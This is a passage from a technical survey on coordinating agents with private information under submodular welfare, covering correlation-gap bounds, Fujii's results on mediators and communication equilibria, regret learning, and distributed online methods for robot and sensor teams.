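1. For each type profile t, fix an optimal joint choice O(t). With t drawn from the prior, O(t) is a coordinated random choice whose expected welfare is the full-information optimum, OPT. Let pₐ be the probability that it contains action a.
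2. By the correlation gap, including each action independently with probability pₐ gives expected welfare of at least (1 − 1/e)·OPT.
3. Now let each agent draw imaginary types for the others and play its part of the optimum for the resulting profile. Averaged over its own type, it takes each of its actions a with probability pₐ. It takes exactly one action, and since types are independent, its choice is independent of the others' choices. By the one-draw-per-agent lemma, expected welfare is at least as high as in step 2.
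4. This random joint strategy is an average over fixed ones, so some fixed joint strategy does at least as well.

For coverage functions, applying the element-by-element proof directly to the agents gives a slightly sharper bound. Let qᵢ be the probability that agent i's part of the optimum covers u. The imitating agents cover u with probability 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ). For n agents and a given sum of the qᵢ, the product is largest when all the qᵢ are equal, so the guarantee is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. For two agents this is 3/4, so the opening example is a worst case.

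### Random menus

Fujii shows that 1−1/e can't be improved for large groups. The example has n agents and n elements worth 1 each. Each element appears on each agent's menu independently with probability 2 ln n / n, and an agent's type is its menu. With a thousand agents, a menu has about 14 elements on average.

Someone who sees all the menus can almost always assign the agents to different elements and cover every element. The probability that such an assignment exists tends to 1 as n grows, by a theorem on random graphs. It fails to exist mainly when some element is on nobody's menu, and with a thousand agents the chance of that is below one in a thousand.

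Now suppose each agent sees only its own menu. Let xᵢ(u) be the probability that agent i covers u under its strategy, averaged over its possible menus. This is at most 2 ln n / n, the probability that u is on the menu. The agents could agree that agent i takes element i whenever it is on the menu, but with a thousand agents, each could follow the plan only 1.4% of the time.

The menus are independent, so all n agents miss u with probability Π(1 − xᵢ(u)). Since every xᵢ(u) is tiny, this is close to e^(−s), where s is the expected number of agents on u. Each agent takes one action, so s averages at most 1 over all elements. Because e^(−s) is convex, the expected number of missed elements is smallest when s is 1 everywhere, and even then the agents miss about n/e elements. For a thousand agents, Fujii's exact inequality limits expected coverage to 63.7% of the universe.

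### Correlated types

If types can be correlated in any way, no constant fraction survives. If every agent simply takes the action that is most valuable alone, submodularity guarantees 1/n of the full-information optimum. Fujii raised this to

1 / [(2 + 1/(1 − 1/e))·√n],

or about 1/(3.6√n). For 100 agents, the guarantee rises from 1% to 2.8%.

Let STR be the expected welfare of the best joint strategy. In the optimum, an agent's action depends on the other agents' types, so it can vary even when the agent's own type is fixed. Fujii calls an action frequent for a given type if an agent of that type takes it in the optimum with probability at least 1/√n, and rare otherwise.

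1. Each type has at most √n frequent actions, since their probabilities sum to at most 1. List them in any order. If every agent plays the jth action on the list for its type, this is a joint strategy, so it is worth at most STR. There are √n such strategies, and by submodularity all the frequent actions together are worth at most √n·STR.
2. Raise the probability of every rare action by a factor of √n, which keeps it at most 1, and let each agent include its rare actions independently at these higher probabilities. An agent may now hold several actions at once, which no strategy allows. But the original probabilities do correspond to a strategy, and by diminishing returns, raising all probabilities by a factor of √n raises expected welfare by at most that factor. The agents' collections of rare actions are therefore together worth at most √n·STR on average.
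3. The optimal choice may still add something to all of these. Its frequent actions add nothing, because they are already present. A rare action occurs in the optimum only 1/√n times as often as in its agent's collection, so each agent's part adds on average at most 1/√n of what its collection is worth alone.
4. An average agent's collection is worth at most STR/(1 − 1/e). To show this, divide the agents into √n teams of √n. If one random team used its collections and the other teams did nothing, every rare action would appear as often as when all the agents imitate the optimum. Once the types are fixed, imitating agents choose independently, so by the correlation gap they achieve at least 1−1/e of the value of a random team. A team is worth at least as much as an average member's collection. The additions in step 3, summed over n agents, are therefore at most √n·STR/(1 − 1/e).

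The optimum is at most the sum of the bounds in steps 1, 2 and 4, which gives the result. Step 4 uses the correlation gap only after fixing the types, so the types can be correlated in any way.

### A hundred crews and ten districts

Fujii's matching example can be illustrated with 100 repair crews and ten districts of 100 houses each. Each crew receives a list with one address per district and can repair one house on the list. Welfare is the number of different houses repaired. All crews have the same address in each of nine districts, but every crew has a different address in the remaining district.

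The elements are pairs (j, m), where j is a district and m is a house number. A type is a list of house numbers ℓ = (ℓ₁, …, ℓ₁₀), and the jth action covers (j, ℓⱼ). The prior picks the special district J at random. In every other district, it picks one random house number that all the crews share. In J, it distributes the 100 addresses among the crews in random order.

If the crews know J, they all go there and repair 100 houses. But a single list looks equally random in every district, so a crew learns nothing about J from its own list. Whatever strategy it follows, it goes to J with probability 1/10. On average, ten crews go to J and repair ten houses. The others all go to the nine shared addresses, where they can repair at most nine houses in total. Expected welfare is therefore at most 19 out of 100. The crews reach this figure by agreeing in advance to send ten crews to each district.

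Fujii's general bound for n agents with k actions each is n/k + k, which is slightly looser and gives 20 here. With k = √n, the bound is 2√n out of n, so for 10,000 agents, acting on one's own type alone achieves at most 2% of the full-information optimum in this example. The guaranteed order of 1/√n is correct, but the constant is still uncertain. For 100 agents, the lowest possible ratio is between 2.8% and 19%.

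### Missing information and missing computing power

Feige's limit for fast algorithms is also 1−1/e, but it comes from limited computing time rather than limited information. The algorithm sees the whole instance, and with unlimited time it could find the best choice by trying them all. In the random-menu example, a planner who sees every menu can find the best assignment quickly, because matching agents to single elements is computationally easy. The agents still lose 37%, since the proof covers every possible strategy, including those that no computer could find.

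With independent types, continuous greedy can give each pair of an agent and a type its own set of actions and weight each action by the probability of that type. Its proof still works if the benchmark is an average over optimal choices instead of a single one, so the resulting strategies achieve 1−1/e of the full-information optimum, up to a small error. The two losses therefore don't multiply either. If there are few enough types to list, a fast algorithm can match the best guarantee possible with unlimited computing power.

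A planner that controls everything also loses welfare by committing before it sees outcomes. Suppose it places sensors that may be faulty. An adaptive planner tests each sensor before placing the next, while a non-adaptive one fixes all positions in advance. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that under matroid constraints, the best non-adaptive plan achieves at least 1−1/e of the best adaptive plan's welfare. Qiu and Singla extended this to other constraints for which suitable negatively dependent random choices exist.

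Communication can remove a loss of information, sometimes with a single message. If one of the 100 crews reads out its list over the radio, every other crew can tell which entry differs from its own and go to that district. The crew that read out its list still doesn't know J, but nobody else is repairing whichever address it picks, so the crews repair 100 houses.

In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) studied how much communication such problems need in general. Their simplest setting has n players and n items, and each player wants any one item from a private list. This is a coverage problem in which every action covers one element. The players send messages to a planner, who assigns the items. Computing power is unlimited, and the guarantee must hold for all possible lists.

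If n players all send one short message at the same time, even a randomised method can't guarantee much more than on the order of 1/√n of the optimum. The players can achieve this order by each naming one random item from their own list. With k rounds of messages, Dobzinski and colleagues guarantee on the order of 1/n^(1/(k+1)) of the optimum. For 10,000 players, ignoring constant factors, that is 1% after one round and 10% after three.

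An auction-based method gets close to the full optimum. All prices start at zero. In each round, every player without an item names one at random from those that would give it the largest profit at current prices. Each named item goes to one of the players who named it, even if another player already holds it, and its price rises by a small amount ε. As prices rise, players with alternatives move away from contested items, and no one has to reveal a whole list. After a number of rounds proportional to log n/ε², the expected number of satisfied players is at least 1/(1 + ε) of the optimum.

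## What a mediator can restore or damage, 2023 to 2026

Communication can recover welfare that agents lose by acting on their own types alone. A mediator can enable this by collecting reports from the agents and privately recommending actions. It can't force anyone to follow a recommendation, so an outcome is an equilibrium only if no agent gains by disobeying.

Suppose again that A can cover x or y, worth 1 each, and that B's type determines which one it must cover, with equal probability. Without communication, the agents cover 1.5 out of 2 on average. If B reports its type truthfully and A obeys when the mediator sends it to the other element, they always cover both. With marginal-gain payoffs, each agent then earns 1, the most it can, so neither has a reason to lie or disobey.

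A mediator can also use the same knowledge to reduce coverage. Suppose A has priority and collects the full value of whatever it covers. A mediator that knows B's type can send A to B's element every time. A earns 1 wherever it goes, so it has no reason to disobey. The pair then covers 1 out of a possible 2, and B earns nothing. If the mediator relied on B's report instead, B would lie about its element to keep A away from it.

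### What the mediator knows

When types are known, a mediator can create a correlated equilibrium. It draws a joint choice at random and tells each agent its own part, and no agent can gain by choosing a different action. A traffic light does this when it sends one road ahead and stops the other. The idea can be extended to private types in several ways, and Forges (1993) proved in *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information* that they are not equivalent. Forges (2006) re-examined some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* because of a mistake in the earlier paper.

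A mediator that knows nothing about types can still give each agent a complete strategy, such as "cover x if your road is open and z if it is blocked". The result is a strategic-form correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by replacing its strategy with another. In a variant, the agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium, each agent sees only the action recommended for its actual type. Fujii knows of no realistic mediator that works this way, but the variant is useful for analysing learning.

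A mediator can also ask each agent to report its type, then recommend actions according to a rule that everyone knows in advance. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, studied this protocol, whose stable outcomes are now known as communication equilibria. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by lying, disobeying, or both. By Myerson's revelation principle, truthful reports of types can reproduce any equilibrium of a protocol with more elaborate messages.

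If the mediator knows the true types or can verify them, agents can still disobey but can't gain by lying. The stable outcomes are then Bayesian solutions. A network planner that can measure where each device is may be in this position, but a volunteer coordinator who has to ask people when they are free usually isn't.

To state the conditions exactly, let π(t) be the distribution from which the mediator draws a joint choice when the reported types are t. In a communication equilibrium, every agent i with true type tᵢ satisfies

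E[vᵢ(a)], with a drawn from π(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), ≥ E[vᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)], with a drawn from π(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ),

for every false report tᵢ′ and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others on the agent's true menu. Both sides average over the other agents' types, given tᵢ. A Bayesian solution has to satisfy the inequality only for tᵢ′ = tᵢ.

A mediator that sees types can coordinate agents in ways that strategy recommendations can't. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) gives an example with two agents, each with two possible types and two actions. The agents should choose matching actions unless both have their second type, when they should choose different ones. No pair of strategies achieves this, because matching in the other three cases forces a match in the fourth. A mediator that sees both types can toss a fair coin to pick one agent's action and then work out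 the other's. Each agent is equally likely to be recommended either action whatever the types are, so its recommendation reveals nothing about the other's type.

Every outcome that strategy recommendations can sustain is also possible in a communication equilibrium, because a mediator can ignore what it knows. Every communication equilibrium is also a Bayesian solution. As the set of equilibria grows, the worst equilibrium either stays the same or gets worse, and the best either stays the same or improves.

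### Bounds for each protocol

Fujii measured both effects in games with monotone submodular welfare. The price of anarchy columns below cover valid utility games, and the price of stability columns cover basic utility games, in which each agent earns exactly its marginal gain. All ratios compare expected welfare with the full-information optimum, and n is the number of agents.

| Protocol | Anarchy, independent types | Anarchy, correlated types | Stability, independent types | Stability, correlated types |
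|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator, or strategy recommendations | 1/2 | order 1/√n | 1−1/e | order 1/√n |
| Reports that may be false (communication equilibrium) | 1/2 | order 1/√n | between 1−1/e and 4/5 | between order 1/√n and 4/5 |
| True types known (Bayesian solution) | between 0.316 and 0.441 | order 1/√n | 1 | 1 |

The resampling proof already gives the 1/2 in the top row. The stability entries in that row equal the strategy representability gap. In a basic utility game, expected welfare is a potential function for whole strategies too, so the best joint strategy is an equilibrium, and recommending strategies at random can't achieve higher expected welfare.

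The example of the 100 repair crews shows how far apart the best and worst equilibria can be when types are correlated. If the crews report their lists, the mediator can send them all to the district where they repair 100 houses. With marginal-gain payoffs, each crew then earns 1, the most it can earn, so it has no reason to lie. But in other equilibria the mediator ignores the reports, and then the crews repair at most 19 houses on average.

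### Why false reports protect the guarantee

With independent types, every communication equilibrium achieves at least half the full-information optimum. The resampling proof needs a change because it relies on the other agents' actions depending only on their own types. With a mediator, those actions may also depend on what agent i reports.

Suppose agent i reports its true type tᵢ, then disobeys and plays its part of the optimum for imaginary types s₋ᵢ. After the proof swaps real and imaginary types, the others respond to the profile (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ). In the same argument for agent j, the other agents respond to (tⱼ, s₋ⱼ). These profiles differ, so the agents' inequalities don't combine into a statement about one joint choice.

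Fujii solves this by letting the agent lie as well.

1. Agent i draws a complete imaginary profile s from the prior, including a type sᵢ for itself. It reports sᵢ, ignores the recommendation and plays oᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), its part of the optimum for its real type and the others' imaginary ones.
2. In a communication equilibrium this can't pay on average. Therefore

E[vᵢ(a)], with a drawn from π(t), ≥ E[vᵢ(oᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), a₋ᵢ)], with a drawn from π(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

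3. Since types are independent, swapping t₋ᵢ and s₋ᵢ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The mediator now draws a from π(s), and agent i plays oᵢ(t). The profiles s and t are the same for every agent.
4. Vetta's argument now applies to the joint choice a and the optimum O(t). The deviations together pay at least f(O(t)) − f(a), so expected welfare W is at least OPT − W, and W ≥ OPT/2.

The option to lie helps because it rules out some bad equilibria. In the example where A has priority, the mediator can't keep sending A to B's element if B can misreport its type.

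### Worse than half when types are known

When types are known, outcomes can fall below 1/2. Fujii extends the priority example to n elements worth 1 each, with n/2 low-priority agents and n/2 high-priority agents. Each low-priority agent has only one action, which covers one random element, while a high-priority agent can cover any element. High-priority agents that cover the same element share its value equally, and a low-priority agent receives value only if no high-priority agent covers its element.

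Take n = 100. The 50 low-priority agents cover 39.5 different elements on average, because some of them coincide. The 50 high-priority agents could cover 50 of the remaining elements, so the optimum is 89.5. Instead, the mediator randomly pairs each high-priority agent with a low-priority one and sends it to its partner's element. The high-priority agents add no coverage, and welfare is 39.5, or 44.1% of the optimum. As n grows, the ratio tends to

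(1 − e^(−1/2)) / (3/2 − e^(−1/2)) ≈ 0.4404.

The high-priority agents have no reason to disobey. The low-priority agents' elements are independent random draws, so the elements the mediator recommends to the high-priority agents are too. A high-priority agent therefore learns nothing from its own recommendation about where the other high-priority agents are. It expects the same competition on every element, so it earns 0.79 on average whether it follows the recommendation or moves to another element.

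Without a mediator, the high-priority agents could each pick an element at random, which is also an equilibrium. They would crowd one another just as much and still earn 0.79 each. But their choices would be independent of the low-priority agents' positions, so the whole group would cover 63.4 elements on average. The mediator reduces coverage to 39.5 just by making the high-priority agents follow the low-priority ones.

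The low-priority agents would undermine this scheme if they could lie. A low-priority agent that named another element at random would usually send its partner elsewhere and might then earn something. The scheme is therefore not a communication equilibrium, and it doesn't contradict the bound of 1/2.

Fujii remarks that a different proportion of agents lowers the ratio slightly. With about 0.567n agents in each group, for example, an optimal choice covers nearly everything, while the pairing scheme covers about 43.3%. The resulting ratio is still well above the proved lower bound of (1−1/e)/2, about 0.316.

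The proof of that minimum uses the fact that any agent can ignore the mediator and play its part of the best joint strategy, which requires knowing only its own type. Let STR be that strategy's expected welfare. If no agent gains by deviating this way, Vetta's argument shows that the expected welfare W satisfies W ≥ STR − W, so W is at least half of STR. With independent types, STR is at least 1−1/e of the full-information optimum, so W is at least (1−1/e)/2 ≈ 0.316 of that optimum.

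The same proof gives a guarantee of about 1/(7.2√n) for correlated types. The 1/√n order can't be improved under any of the protocols, because the mediator can always ignore the types, and even the best joint strategy may achieve only that order.

The proof multiplies the loss from self-interest by the loss from missing information, but nobody has found a game in which a Bayesian solution incurs both losses in full. It is also unknown whether Bayesian solutions can fall below 1/2 in basic utility games, where the price of anarchy is known only to lie between 0.316 and 1/2. The pairing example doesn't settle this, because with marginal-gain payoffs a high-priority agent would earn nothing on its partner's element and would leave it.

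### What the best mediator can achieve

In a basic utility game, a mediator that knows the true types can reach the full-information optimum. For each type profile, it recommends an optimal joint choice, which is an equilibrium when everyone's type is known. An agent that knows only its own type and recommendation can't gain by disobeying, because disobeying doesn't help in any type profile and so doesn't help on average. This holds even if types are correlated.

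This result ignores computing time, and Feige's limit still applies to finding the best joint choice. A mediator could start from a choice that guarantees 1−1/e, then simulate profitable moves by the agents until none remain. In a basic utility game, each move raises welfare, so the final recommendations keep the guarantee, and agents will follow them. As with designed payoffs, this may take very many moves.

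In general valid utility games, even a mediator that knows all the types can't guarantee more than 1/2 of the optimal welfare, because the best equilibrium can be that poor even when no player has private information.

The need for truthful reports can cost welfare even in basic utility games. Fujii shows this with two agents and elements x, y and z, worth 2, 1 and a small amount ε. A's type forces it to cover either z or x, with equal probability. B has only one type and can cover either x and z together, or y. Each agent earns its marginal gain:

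| A covers | B covers | Welfare | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | x and z | 2 + ε | 0 | 2 |
| z | y | 1 + ε | ε | 1 |
| x | x and z | 2 + ε | 0 | ε |
| x | y | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best plan sends B to x and z when A covers z, and to y when A covers x. Its expected welfare is (5 + ε)/2. But A prefers B to cover y whatever A's type is. If one report made the mediator more likely to send B to y, A would always make that report. So in a communication equilibrium, the recommendation to B can't depend on A's report.

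B then learns nothing about A's type from a recommendation to cover y. B expects to earn 1 + ε/2 from covering x and z and only 1 from covering y, so it always covers x and z. Welfare is 2 + ε, which tends to 4/5 of the optimum as ε tends to zero. When A's type is z, lying would gain A only ε and reduce the group's welfare by 1, but that incentive is enough to make A's reports useless.

Other weights and probabilities don't bring the ratio below 4/5 in this kind of example. If A covers z with probability r, the worst weights give a ratio of about 1/(1 + r(1 − r)), which is smallest at r = 1/2. A lower ratio would require a game with a different structure.

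The random-menu example limits strategy recommendations to 1−1/e, but it doesn't impose that limit on communication equilibria. If the agents reported their menus, a mediator could almost always assign them all to different elements. With marginal-gain payoffs, nearly every agent would then earn the maximum of 1, so an agent could gain almost nothing on average by lying.

### Learning a communication equilibrium

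Agents can learn the recommendations for a communication equilibrium without a mediator by playing the same game repeatedly. In each round, an agent chooses a plan, which gives the probabilities of its actions for each type it may have. Fujii evaluates these plans by untruthful swap regret, the most the agent could have gained by lying about its type and disobeying its recommendations.

Let uᵣ(t, a) be an agent's expected payoff in round r from taking action a when its type is t. A rule ψ says which type to imitate, and a rule φ says which action to take instead of the one drawn. Over T rounds, the agent's untruthful swap regret is

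max over ψ and φ of Σᵣ E[uᵣ(t, φ(t, a′)) − uᵣ(t, a)],

where a is drawn from the agent's plan for its true type t, and a′ from its plan for type ψ(t) in the same round.

This can reveal missed gains that ordinary swap regret, measured separately for each type, doesn't detect. Suppose an agent can cover x or y on both open and blocked days, while another agent alternates between them. Under its plan for open days, the agent always picks the free element, and under its plan for blocked days, it picks x or y at random with equal probability. Swapping x and y on blocked days wouldn't help, because each was free half the time. But if it had used its open-day plan on blocked days too, it would always have picked the free element.

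If every agent's average untruthful swap regret tends to zero, the history of play approaches the set of communication equilibria. After T rounds, a mediator can pick one past round at random, ask the agents for their types, and recommend actions drawn from the plans they used in that round. An agent would gain at most its average regret by lying, disobeying or both, so agents with low regret have little reason to do either.

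Fujii's learning algorithm works in three steps.

1. It writes a plan as a list of probabilities x, one for each pair of a type and an action. A combination of imitating another type and replacing actions then becomes a linear map Q, which turns x into a new plan Qx.
2. In each round, the algorithm holds a current guess Q at the most profitable deviation, and the agent plays a plan with Qx = x, so this deviation would change nothing. The agent's regret is then the amount by which the best fixed deviation beats the sequence of guesses. This reduces the problem to learning good guesses. The plan itself comes from an eigenvector calculation.
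3. It divides the choice of Q into many small learning problems. For each type, one problem is which type to imitate. For each combination of true type, imitated type and drawn action, another is which action to take instead.

With 100 types and ten actions, this makes 100,100 small problems. For k types and m actions, total regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √(T · max{log k, m log m}), plus a term that doesn't grow with T. With ten actions, m log m is the larger of the two unless there are more than ten billion types. Ignoring constant factors, reducing average regret to 1% of the largest possible payoff takes about 230,000 rounds. A later version, *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (Fujii, 2025), states that the bound is tight in the number of types.

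A computer can find an approximate communication equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating this learning process. Approximate Bayes-Nash equilibria are believed to be much harder to find, even with two players and a fixed number of actions. After every round of the learning process, each agent learns what each action would have earned on average for each of its types. This is more feedback than in the method Hartline and colleagues studied, where agents see only their own payoffs.

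In valid utility games with independent types, the learned equilibria have at least half the optimal welfare, the same guarantee as for simpler no-regret learning. Their advantage is that agents are willing to follow the mediator's recommendations after seeing them, whereas in a coarse correlated equilibrium an agent might then prefer to disobey.

Learning alone doesn't recover the welfare lost to private types. In every round, each agent still acts only on its own type, so average welfare can't exceed that of the best joint strategy. In the opening example, A and B can learn to cover 1.5 on average but not 2. A mediator can do better only by using one agent's report to choose another's action.

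### Open ranges and work in 2026

In an October 2025 talk, Fujii still gave these ranges for independent types: 0.316 to 0.441 for the price of anarchy of Bayesian solutions, and 1−1/e to 4/5 for the price of stability of communication equilibria. For correlated types, the lower bound on the price of stability falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the upper bound is still 4/5. Research on mediators in 2026 has mostly concerned other games.

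*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies symmetric games in which each player wants to raise its action when the others raise theirs. Agents in a coverage problem have the opposite incentive, since they prefer to avoid one another. But whenever sharing information could raise total welfare in these games, requiring truthful reports similarly makes the best achievable outcome strictly worse. In some of the games, such as price competition between firms that each know only their own costs, no useful communication is possible. Communication can sometimes help if the private information concerns demand instead.

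Fujii's bounds also assume that the mediator commits to its rule in advance. In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) consider a mediator that has private information and chooses the rule only after learning it. The mediator may then be unable to achieve the best communication equilibrium, because its choice of rule can reveal information to the agents.

Payments can solve the problem in the example with weights 2, 1 and ε. If the mediator pays A slightly more than ε whenever A reports that it covers z, A reports truthfully in both cases, and the agents reach the full-information optimum. The mediator has to keep paying, because A would lie again without the payment.

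Payments can shrink over time if the target is already an equilibrium and the agents only need help reaching it. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a mediator that doesn't know the agents' payoffs and sees only the outcome of each round. The mediator learns enough about the payoffs to steer no-regret learners towards the equilibrium it prefers, and its average payment over T rounds falls roughly as T^(−1/8). Under this bound, halving the average payment takes about 256 times as many rounds.

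## Teams of machines that coordinate online, 2017 to 2026

A team of robots or sensors with one owner can share a single goal, so its members don't need payments or other incentives to report truthfully. But their radio links are often limited, and they may learn an action's value only after taking it. Locally greedy choice suits such teams because each agent decides only once and the group still gets at least half the optimal welfare, but each agent must know every earlier choice.

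### Greedy choice with missing links

Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, dropped this requirement. In their model, agents choose in a fixed order, but each sees only some of the earlier choices and takes the action with the largest marginal gain over those. If none of the n agents sees any earlier choice, the guarantee is 1/n of the optimum. Each agent then takes the action that is most valuable on its own, so the group's value is at least that of any single agent's action in the optimum. The values of those n actions sum to at least the optimum, so the largest is at least 1/n of it.

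Adding a third agent to the running example shows how one missing link can reduce welfare. A can cover x or y, B can cover x or the worthless z, and C can cover x or v. Elements x, y and v are worth 1 each. The agents choose in the order A, B, C, and each sees only the choice just before its own. A may take x. B sees this and may take z, since x would add nothing. C sees only that B took z, so it may also take x. Welfare is then 1 out of a possible 3. If C could also see A's choice, it would take v and welfare would be 2.

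Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, derived a bound for any network. A group is fully linked if, for any two members, the one that chooses later sees the other's choice. Suppose k fully linked groups together contain all the agents, and let S be the agents' joint choice and O the optimal one.

1. As in the greedy proof, f(O) is at most f(S) plus the gains that the optimal actions would each add to S. Each would add at least as much to the choices its agent could see, and the agent took something at least as good. So f(O) ≤ f(S) + G, where G is the total of the gains as they appeared to the agents.
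2. In a fully linked group, each agent saw all the earlier members' choices. Its apparent gain is therefore at most what it added to those choices. Over the group, these additions sum to the value of the group's own choices, which is at most f(S).
3. G is therefore at most k·f(S), and the ratio is at least 1/(k + 1).

A complete network has k = 1, which gives the usual guarantee of 1/2. The line of three agents needs two groups, so its guarantee is 1/3, which the example attains.

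Grimsman and colleagues refined the count by letting groups overlap and giving each a weight. For each agent, the weights of the groups containing it must add up to at least 1, and k* is the smallest possible total weight of all the groups. The worst-case ratio lies between 1/(k* + 1) and 1/k*. Five agents in a ring, each linked to its two neighbours, would need three whole groups, but a weight of 1/2 on each neighbouring pair gives k* = 2.5. This raises the lower bound on the worst-case ratio from 25% to 28.6%. Another of their results shows that this ratio is at most 33.3%.

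Removing a single link from a complete network lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/3, unless the link joins the last two agents, in which case the guarantee stays at 1/2. If the number of links is limited, it is usually best to split the agents into groups of roughly equal size, link everyone within each group and leave the groups unconnected. With ten agents, 12 links allow groups of four, three and three, for a guarantee of 25%. More links don't raise the guarantee until there are 20, which allow two groups of five and a guarantee of 33%. When links differ in cost, finding the suitable network with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, according to *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), although approximate methods exist.

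Gharesifard and Smith also simulated 50 agents that each chose one of three randomly placed discs in a square. They ran greedy choice on 100 random networks and compared the area covered with a score for each network. The score is the share of 50 equal elements that the agents would cover if each could take any element and took the lowest-numbered one it hadn't seen anyone take. This share is an upper limit on what the network can guarantee. Its rank correlation with the area covered was 0.92, so the score can be used to compare networks with little computation. The simulation is less informative about how close greedy choice came to the optimum, because Gharesifard and Smith measured coverage as a share of the square, and 50 discs of that size would cover only 77% of it even without any overlap.

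### Learning from rounds that are over

Drones that follow moving targets can't evaluate their options in advance, because they don't know where the targets will go. In the online version of the problem, the agents choose actions in each round t and only then learn about that round's welfare function fₜ. Their regret is the amount by which total welfare falls short of a fixed fraction of the optimum. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, average welfare approaches or exceeds that fraction of the average optimum.

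In 2023 Xu, Zhou and Tzoumas introduced online sequential greedy (OSG). Each agent runs a learning algorithm that rewards an action by its marginal gain over the earlier agents' actions in the same round. The greedy proof requires only that each agent's choice do at least as well as its optimal action would, given the earlier choices. A learning agent meets this condition on average, up to its regret, so OSG keeps the greedy ratio of 1/(1 + c) for curvature c, but it needs a complete network.

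The benchmark is demanding because the optimal joint choice may change from round to round. P counts these changes, with each switch by one agent adding 2. OSG's regret bound over T rounds grows as √(P·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 50 switches in 10,000 rounds, P is 100 and √(P·T) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If just one agent's best action changes in every round, P is about 2T, so the bound grows in proportion to T and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

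### Climbing an altered function

Agents can also keep probabilities for their actions and adjust them to increase expected welfare. This is gradient ascent on the multilinear extension, which is the expected welfare when agents draw their actions independently. It can stop at half the optimum, as it does at the bad equilibrium of the original running example. Two online methods, MA-OSMA and MA-OSEA, avoid this by using gradients of an altered version of the multilinear extension, and they achieve an approximation ratio of (1 − e^(−c))/c.

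Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives*, raised the ratio to 1 − c/e with a method called MA-SPL. Each agent keeps its own probabilities and an estimate of everyone else's. In every round it does the following:

1. It draws one action from its own probabilities and takes it.
2. It exchanges estimates with its neighbours and averages them.
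3. It draws a number p between 0 and 1 from a density proportional to eᵖ, and imagines that each other agent acts with only p times its estimated probability. It then draws imaginary actions for the others on this basis.
4. It computes the marginal gain of each of its own actions on top of the imaginary ones, raises its probabilities in proportion to these gains and adjusts them so that they sum to at most 1.

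Steps 3 and 4 reproduce the random experiment that Filmus and Ward used to define their altered objective. The agents therefore learn from payoffs like those that guarantee 1−1/e at every equilibrium.

The guarantee improves further, to 1 − c/e, when each action gets a fixed extra credit equal to 1/e times what it would add if the group had taken every other action on the list. Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward had earlier separated out the same additive part of the welfare function for a planner.

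Zhang and colleagues also designed MA-MPL, which doesn't need to know how far the welfare function is from submodular. For submodular functions, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Ratio | c = 1/2 | c = 1 | Regret grows as | Network | Exchanges per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSG | 1/(1 + c) | 67% | 50% | √(P·T) | complete | about 1 |
| MA-OSMA, MA-OSEA | (1 − e^(−c))/c | 79% | 63% | √(P·T/(1 − τ)) | connected | about 1 |
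| MA-SPL | 1 − c/e | 82% | 63% | √(P·T/(1 − τ)) | connected | about 1 |
| MA-MPL | 1 − 1/e | 63% | 63% | d·√(P·T) | connected | about √T |

Here d is the number of links between the two most distant agents, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly averaging with neighbours spreads information. In a complete network with equal weights, τ is 0. In a ring of 20 agents that each weight themselves and their two neighbours equally, τ is 0.967, which makes the regret bound about 5.5 times as large.

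MA-SPL improves on MA-OSMA only when the curvature c is below 1. It also doesn't need the value of c, whereas MA-OSMA and MA-OSEA do. Sun and colleagues showed that weak sensors have small curvature, so the choice of method matters less for them. At c = 0.1, OSG guarantees 91% and MA-SPL 96%.

### Twenty trackers and thirty targets

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods in simulation, with 20 agents tracking 30 targets on a plane. The agents made 1,250 decisions over 25 seconds, each a choice of one of eight directions and one of three speeds. Some targets moved at random, some moved mostly in straight lines, and some fled when an agent came within 20 units. Welfare was calculated by dividing 1 by each target's distance to its nearest agent and adding up the results.

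They compared MA-SPL and MA-MPL with OSG, MA-OSMA and MA-OSEA, averaging five runs for each. For the methods that don't require a complete network, they used both a complete one and a random one with about four links per agent. MA-SPL had clearly higher average welfare than MA-OSMA and MA-OSEA in all three mixtures of targets. It also brought agents closer to their nearest five targets and got more targets within one unit of an agent. The highest welfare the methods reached was lower when more of the targets fled. The results appear only as curves.

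The extra distance measures are useful because 1 divided by distance gives a lot of weight to very close targets. A target at a distance of 0.1 counts as much as ten targets at a distance of 1, so a few close approaches can dominate the average.

The ordering agrees with the theorems, but the theorems don't explain it by themselves. They compare guaranteed minimums, and a method with a lower minimum can still do better on a particular task. They also judge each round against the best joint move from the agents' current positions, so an agent that followed a poor path faces an easier comparison afterwards. Fleeing targets make this worse because they respond to the agents' movements. If targets that turn at random change the best joint move in most rounds, the regret bound may also be too large to be informative.

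The simulation also allowed frequent communication. Each MA-SPL agent made 50 decisions a second and sent its neighbours 480 probabilities for each one. MA-MPL used 15 exchanges per decision, or 750 a second. Its theorem requires on the order of √T exchanges, about 35 here, and far more random samples than the ten per estimate that the simulation used.

### Measurements that complement each other

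Diminishing returns fail when one measurement makes another more useful. Suppose a target's east-west position has a variance of 9 and its north-south position an independent variance of 1, for a total of 10. One sensor can measure the sum of the two coordinates exactly, and another can measure the north-south coordinate exactly. Used alone, the north-south sensor reduces the total variance by 1. If the other sensor reports first, the total variance falls to 1.8, and the north-south sensor then removes all 1.8.

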